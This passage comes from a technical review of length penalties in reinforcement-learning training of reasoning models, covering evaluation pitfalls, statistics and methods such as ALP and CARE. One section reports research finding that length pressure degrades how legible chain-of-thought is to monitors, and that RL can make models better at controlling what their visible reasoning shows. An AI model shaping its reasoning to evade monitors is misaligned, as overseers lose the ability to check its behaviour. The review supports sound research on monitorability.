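The run without length control shows how much of the change comes from the penalty and how much from ordinary training under a cap. Responses can shorten for reasons unrelated to the penalty. In early trials for *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota, 2026), response length and accuracy both fell without one. The model was being updated many times on each batch of responses, and the problem disappeared when it was updated only once per batch.

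Length should also be averaged over every response the model writes. Nohara and colleagues tried GFPO, a method that samples 16 responses and trains on the eight shortest. Over the whole run, responses grew longer than they did with no length control. They seemed to get shorter early in training only because their software averaged just the eight responses it had kept.

### The length at which accuracy peaks

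Nohara and colleagues followed most of this procedure. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics, and the DeepSeek model on programming as well. They used the same number of steps in all runs for a given model and subject, and capped responses at 16,000 tokens. Fewer than 10% of responses exceeded the cap at the start, so the cap itself put little pressure on length.

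The experiments with the DeepSeek model on mathematics compared five methods. GRPO and DAPO had no length penalty. The other three were Arora and Zanette's reward, ALP and DRPO, each tested at several strengths. The experiments with the other models and on programming compared only DAPO and ALP, a natural pair because ALP with a weight of zero is the same as DAPO.

In many of these settings, accuracy rose with average length up to a point and then levelled off or fell. The DeepSeek model's accuracy peaked at an intermediate length on all four mathematics benchmarks and both programming benchmarks. The largest difference was for Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME 2024, where the best ALP run scored 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens, compared with 19.5% for DAPO with over 12,000.

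In a further test on the DeepSeek model, raising the test limit from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens left the pattern unchanged, so the models with the longest responses were not losing points merely because the limit cut them off. The strongly penalised versions also still did worse when every run had equal computing time, even though shorter responses take less time to generate and so allow more training steps.

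The peak did not appear in every case. For Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO without a penalty matched or slightly beat the best ALP run. On AIME 2025, accuracy kept rising with length for both Qwen models, from 27.4% to 35.6% for Qwen3-1.7B and from 13.3% to 21.5% for Qwen3-4B-Base. Nohara and colleagues suggest that AIME 2025 is harder and that none of their models reached the length at which accuracy would start to fall. That explanation is less convincing for Qwen3-4B-Base, whose longest versions scored about 20% on both years' competitions. Each competition has only 30 questions, so the opposite trends may be due more to the particular questions than to difficulty.

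When accuracy peaks at a certain response length, comparing methods at different lengths is misleading. If an unpenalised model's responses are longer than that, almost any method that shortens them moderately will raise accuracy. This benefit is real, but it does not show that the method is better than others. The three penalties gave similar curves on the DeepSeek model, which suggests that much of the gain comes from reaching a good length.

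### Why the most common answer keeps improving

Nohara and colleagues also measured what they call mode accuracy, the share of questions for which the most common final answer across a model's responses was right. It generally kept rising with length, even where the accuracy of single responses had stopped rising or begun to fall.

This can happen when longer reasoning makes answers less consistent. Take ten questions with illustrative solve rates:

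| Model | Most common answer is correct | Most common answer is wrong | Mode accuracy | Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter reasoning | 6 questions, each solved 90% of the time | 4 questions, each solved 10% of the time | 60% | 58.0% |
| Longer reasoning | 7 questions, each solved 75% of the time | 3 questions, each solved 10% of the time | 70% | 55.5% |

The model with longer responses finds the right answer to one more question but is less reliable on the others. To measure this inconsistency, Nohara and colleagues calculated the share of responses that differ from the most common answer. This share rose steadily with length on Qwen3-4B-Base. On the other models, it was usually lowest near the length with the best pass@1. Very short responses varied because the model had not converged on an answer, while very long ones varied even though the most common answer was more often correct.

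Lower consistency describes the decline better than it explains it, because responses almost necessarily become less consistent when the most common answer is right more often and single responses are right less often. The study does not establish why long traces make responses less consistent. One possibility is that each extra step gives the model another chance to abandon a correct answer.

Pass@1 is the right measure for a user who asks once. A user who samples many responses and takes the most common answer may do better with the model that gives longer responses, so a shortening method could preserve pass@1 and still make that user's results worse. But that model uses more tokens per response, so a fair test would give both models the same total number of tokens. If one model uses 6,600 tokens per response and the other uses 12,000, the first could make nearly twice as many attempts.

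### How many runs are enough

A benchmark score varies by chance with the test questions chosen, the responses sampled and the training run. Sampling more responses per question reduces only the error from response sampling. Nohara and colleagues sampled 64 responses per AIME question, which reduces that error to about one point at 20% accuracy. The error from using only 30 questions and a single training run remains.

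Accuracy often differs as much between training runs of the same method as it does between methods. If the standard deviation across runs is one point, the difference between two methods' mean accuracies has a standard error of √(2/n) points with n independent runs per method, or about 1.4 points with one run each.

| Runs of each method | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 points |
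| 3 | 0.8 points |
| 8 | 0.5 points |

Single runs therefore cannot reliably detect a one-point advantage. Reporting the best of several settings also tends to overstate a method's accuracy, because the top score is partly due to luck. If ten settings were equally good and the standard deviation was again one point, the best would typically score about 1.5 points above their true accuracy. Measuring the chosen setting's accuracy on a different set of questions removes the part of this bias that comes from the test questions, and retraining at that setting removes the part that comes from a lucky run.

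Results should include failed runs, because omitting them makes a method that often fails look dependable. Nohara and colleagues reported that one ALP run, with a weight of 0.0001, became unstable and failed, then succeeded when they restarted it with the same settings.

### A few questions carry most of the effect

A benchmark average can hide a loss of accuracy because accuracy on most questions is insensitive to reasoning length. *To Think or Not to Think* found that length matters mainly for partly solvable questions, which a model solves more than 25% and at most 75% of the time. The paper's counts of easy and hard questions show that few questions fall in this range.

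| Model | Partly solvable on GSM8K | Partly solvable on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 82 of 1,319 (6.2%) | 36 of 500 (7.2%) |
| Qwen3-4B | 39 of 1,319 (3.0%) | 20 of 500 (4.0%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 25 of 1,319 (1.9%) | 23 of 500 (4.6%) |

If shortening lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on its 23 sensitive MATH-500 questions by ten points, the benchmark average would fall by less than half a point. Most evaluations would report that as no loss. Grouping the questions by how often the original model solved them would reveal the drop, although 23 questions are too few to measure it precisely.

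The finding comes from comparing 64 responses to each question, without training the models to write more or less. A response may be long because the model was already failing to find the answer, so the comparison doesn't prove that extra length caused the error. It also covers only the lengths a model naturally produces, so it offers little evidence that accuracy would hold under a cap that cuts responses to a fraction of their usual length.

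The paper turns the finding into a training method, Contrastive Accuracy Reward Estimation (CARE). For each question, CARE samples 16 responses and compares the accuracy of the eight shortest with that of the eight longest. With L as the response length and L_max as the limit of 6,144 tokens, the reward is

r − L/L_max if the shorter half is more accurate,

r + L/L_max if the longer half is more accurate,

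and r alone if they tie. CARE passes the ranking test in all three cases. It also applies no length pressure when every response is correct, which is where ALP's pressure has the most effect.

However, CARE often acts on chance differences. If the model solves a question half the time and length makes no difference, a group's eight correct responses will fall evenly between the halves only 38% of the time. In the other 62%, CARE rewards shorter or longer responses at full strength. These errors are equally likely in both directions, so they add noise but should not systematically change length.

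The table gives averages over four mathematics benchmarks for Qwen3-1.7B. The half-strength version of CARE happens to match GRPO's length almost exactly.

| Training | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1% | 11,586 |
| GRPO, no length reward | 41.2% | 9,049 |
| ALP | 42.3% | 9,862 |
| CARE at half strength | 42.2% | 9,056 |
| CARE | 43.8% | 8,154 |

At equal length, CARE led GRPO by about one point in accuracy. Full-strength CARE led by 2.6 points with 10% fewer tokens. Its lead was also 2.6 points on Qwen3-4B, and one point on Qwen3-8B. The paper's headline figure is up to 37% fewer tokens than the original model, but plain GRPO under the same cap already saved 22% to 30%. CARE saved a further 8% to 11%.

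Some of the accuracy gain may also be due to chance. On Qwen3-4B, CARE and two close variants all scored about 53% on AIME 2025. On AIME 2026, CARE scored 55.6%, while the variants scored 52.0% and 51.3%, both below GRPO's 52.6%. The three rewards are so similar that the gap of about four points on AIME 2026, which did not appear on AIME 2025, is probably due to chance.

### Gains on short traces and losses on long ones

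*StartLux-Decision* (Zhuang, Su and colleagues, 2026) shows the same problem with averages on a different kind of task. Its models choose among listed options and assign a probability to each, for example when deciding whether a policy requires a request to be approved. Some versions reason first when they are less than 90% confident. Reinforcement learning rewards reasoning that improves the probabilities and subtracts 0.0001 from the reward for each token beyond a soft budget.

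Zhuang and colleagues varied this budget on a 4-billion-parameter model and trained a copy with no length penalty. All versions had to stop by 4,096 tokens. The general test has 2,986 examples similar to the training data. DecisionPivot contains pairs of computational problems that differ in one decisive detail, and a model gets credit for a pair only if it answers both problems correctly.

| Training | General accuracy | Tokens on the general test | DecisionPivot accuracy |
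|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 74.4% | 1,140 | 60.4% |
| No length penalty | 74.5% | 1,186 | 61.7% |
| Budget of 3,072 | 74.8% | 722 | 59.9% |
| Budget of 2,048 | 74.3% | 677 | 59.2% |
| Budget of 512 | 74.6% | 511 | 52.9% |

The measured loss of accuracy depends on both the test and the baseline. The 512-token budget more than halved length with no apparent loss of accuracy on the general test, but it lost 7.5 points on DecisionPivot. The released model, with a budget of 3,072 tokens, scored about half a point below the model before reinforcement learning, which is within the margin of error, but 1.8 points below the copy trained without a length penalty.

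Zhuang and colleagues then grouped the DecisionPivot problems by the length of the model's traces before reinforcement learning. With a budget of 2,048 tokens, accuracy rose by 2.5 points on problems that had taken fewer than 512 tokens but fell by 5.9 points on those that had taken between 2,048 and 4,095. Raising the budget to 3,072 tokens reduced that drop to 4.2 points.

Average accuracy can also rise while accuracy on some problems falls. The 9-billion-parameter model's DecisionPivot accuracy rose from 53.3% to 59.9% with the larger budget. Before training, 54% of its traces had reached the 4,096-token limit, and accuracy on these problems rose by 7.3 points. On problems where it had finished after 2,048 tokens or more, accuracy fell by 3.4 points.

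Some of these changes might appear without any training. Whether a trace narrowly finishes or hits the limit depends partly on luck, so a second attempt by the same model would probably do worse on problems where the first narrowly finished and better on those where it hit the limit. Running the original model twice would measure how much results change for this reason. This effect cannot easily explain the difference between the two budgets, because both comparisons use the same groups of problems.

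### What a monitor can still read

Shortening can also remove reasoning that people or other models would use to check for misbehaviour. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Monitorability Is Trainable* by training GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, with a length penalty that applied only to correct answers. Another language model rated how completely and legibly the reasoning supported the final output, on a scale from 0 to 4. On GPQA Diamond, the average rating fell from 3.79 to 3.62 after 100 steps and 3.48 after 200. The falls over 200 steps were smaller on AIME, from 3.87 to 3.63, and on MMLU-Pro, from 3.96 to 3.87. Further training to make the reasoning more informative about the output recovered 56% of the loss on GPQA Diamond and kept 80% of the token savings. This is good evidence that length pressure can make reasoning less complete or legible, but the ratings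 don't measure whether a monitor would catch bad behaviour. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning can make models better at controlling what their visible reasoning shows, but this finding is about reinforcement learning in general, not length penalties.

### Combining accuracy and length in one score

Some evaluations combine the two results in an accuracy-efficiency score. A common form is

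score = length saved + β × accuracy gained, if accuracy rises

score = length saved − γ × accuracy lost, if accuracy falls

where each change is a fraction of the baseline's value. A model that halves length and lowers accuracy from 50% to 45% has saved 0.5 and lost 0.1. With γ = 5, its score is zero, the same as the baseline's.

Which method scores higher can depend on the weight γ, as LACONIC's results for DeepScaleR show. The original model reached 51.1% accuracy with 5,176 tokens. A budget of 2,000 gave 50.3% with 2,462 tokens, and a budget of 1,000 gave 47.1% with 1,643. The table shows both budgets' scores at three values of γ, measured against the original model and against plain GRPO, which reached 48.4% with 3,484 tokens. Since the larger budget beat GRPO on accuracy, its score in that comparison uses β, set here to 3.

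| γ | Budget of 2,000, against the original | Budget of 1,000, against the original | Budget of 2,000, against GRPO | Budget of 1,000, against GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.39 |

With the original model as the baseline, the smaller budget ranks higher when γ is below about 2.5, and the larger one ranks higher above that. With GRPO as the baseline, the ranking switches at about 4.4, so the baseline determines which budget ranks higher at γ = 3.

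Measuring accuracy loss as a fraction of the baseline also makes the same drop count more on tests where the baseline is lower. A one-point drop is a loss of 0.05 from a baseline of 20%, but only 0.011 from a baseline of 90%. Averaging accuracy over benchmarks and then calculating the score can therefore give a different ranking from calculating a score for each benchmark and averaging those.

An accuracy-efficiency score trades tokens against correct answers at a fixed, arbitrary rate, just as a fixed length penalty does. An evaluator can avoid choosing a rate by setting the largest acceptable loss of accuracy and selecting the method that uses the fewest tokens within that limit. If the limit is one point below the original DeepScaleR, only the 2,000-token budget qualifies, but if it is five points, the 1,000-token budget is the best choice. Applying the limit separately to easy, partly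 solvable and hard questions would also reveal losses like those on DecisionPivot's long computations.
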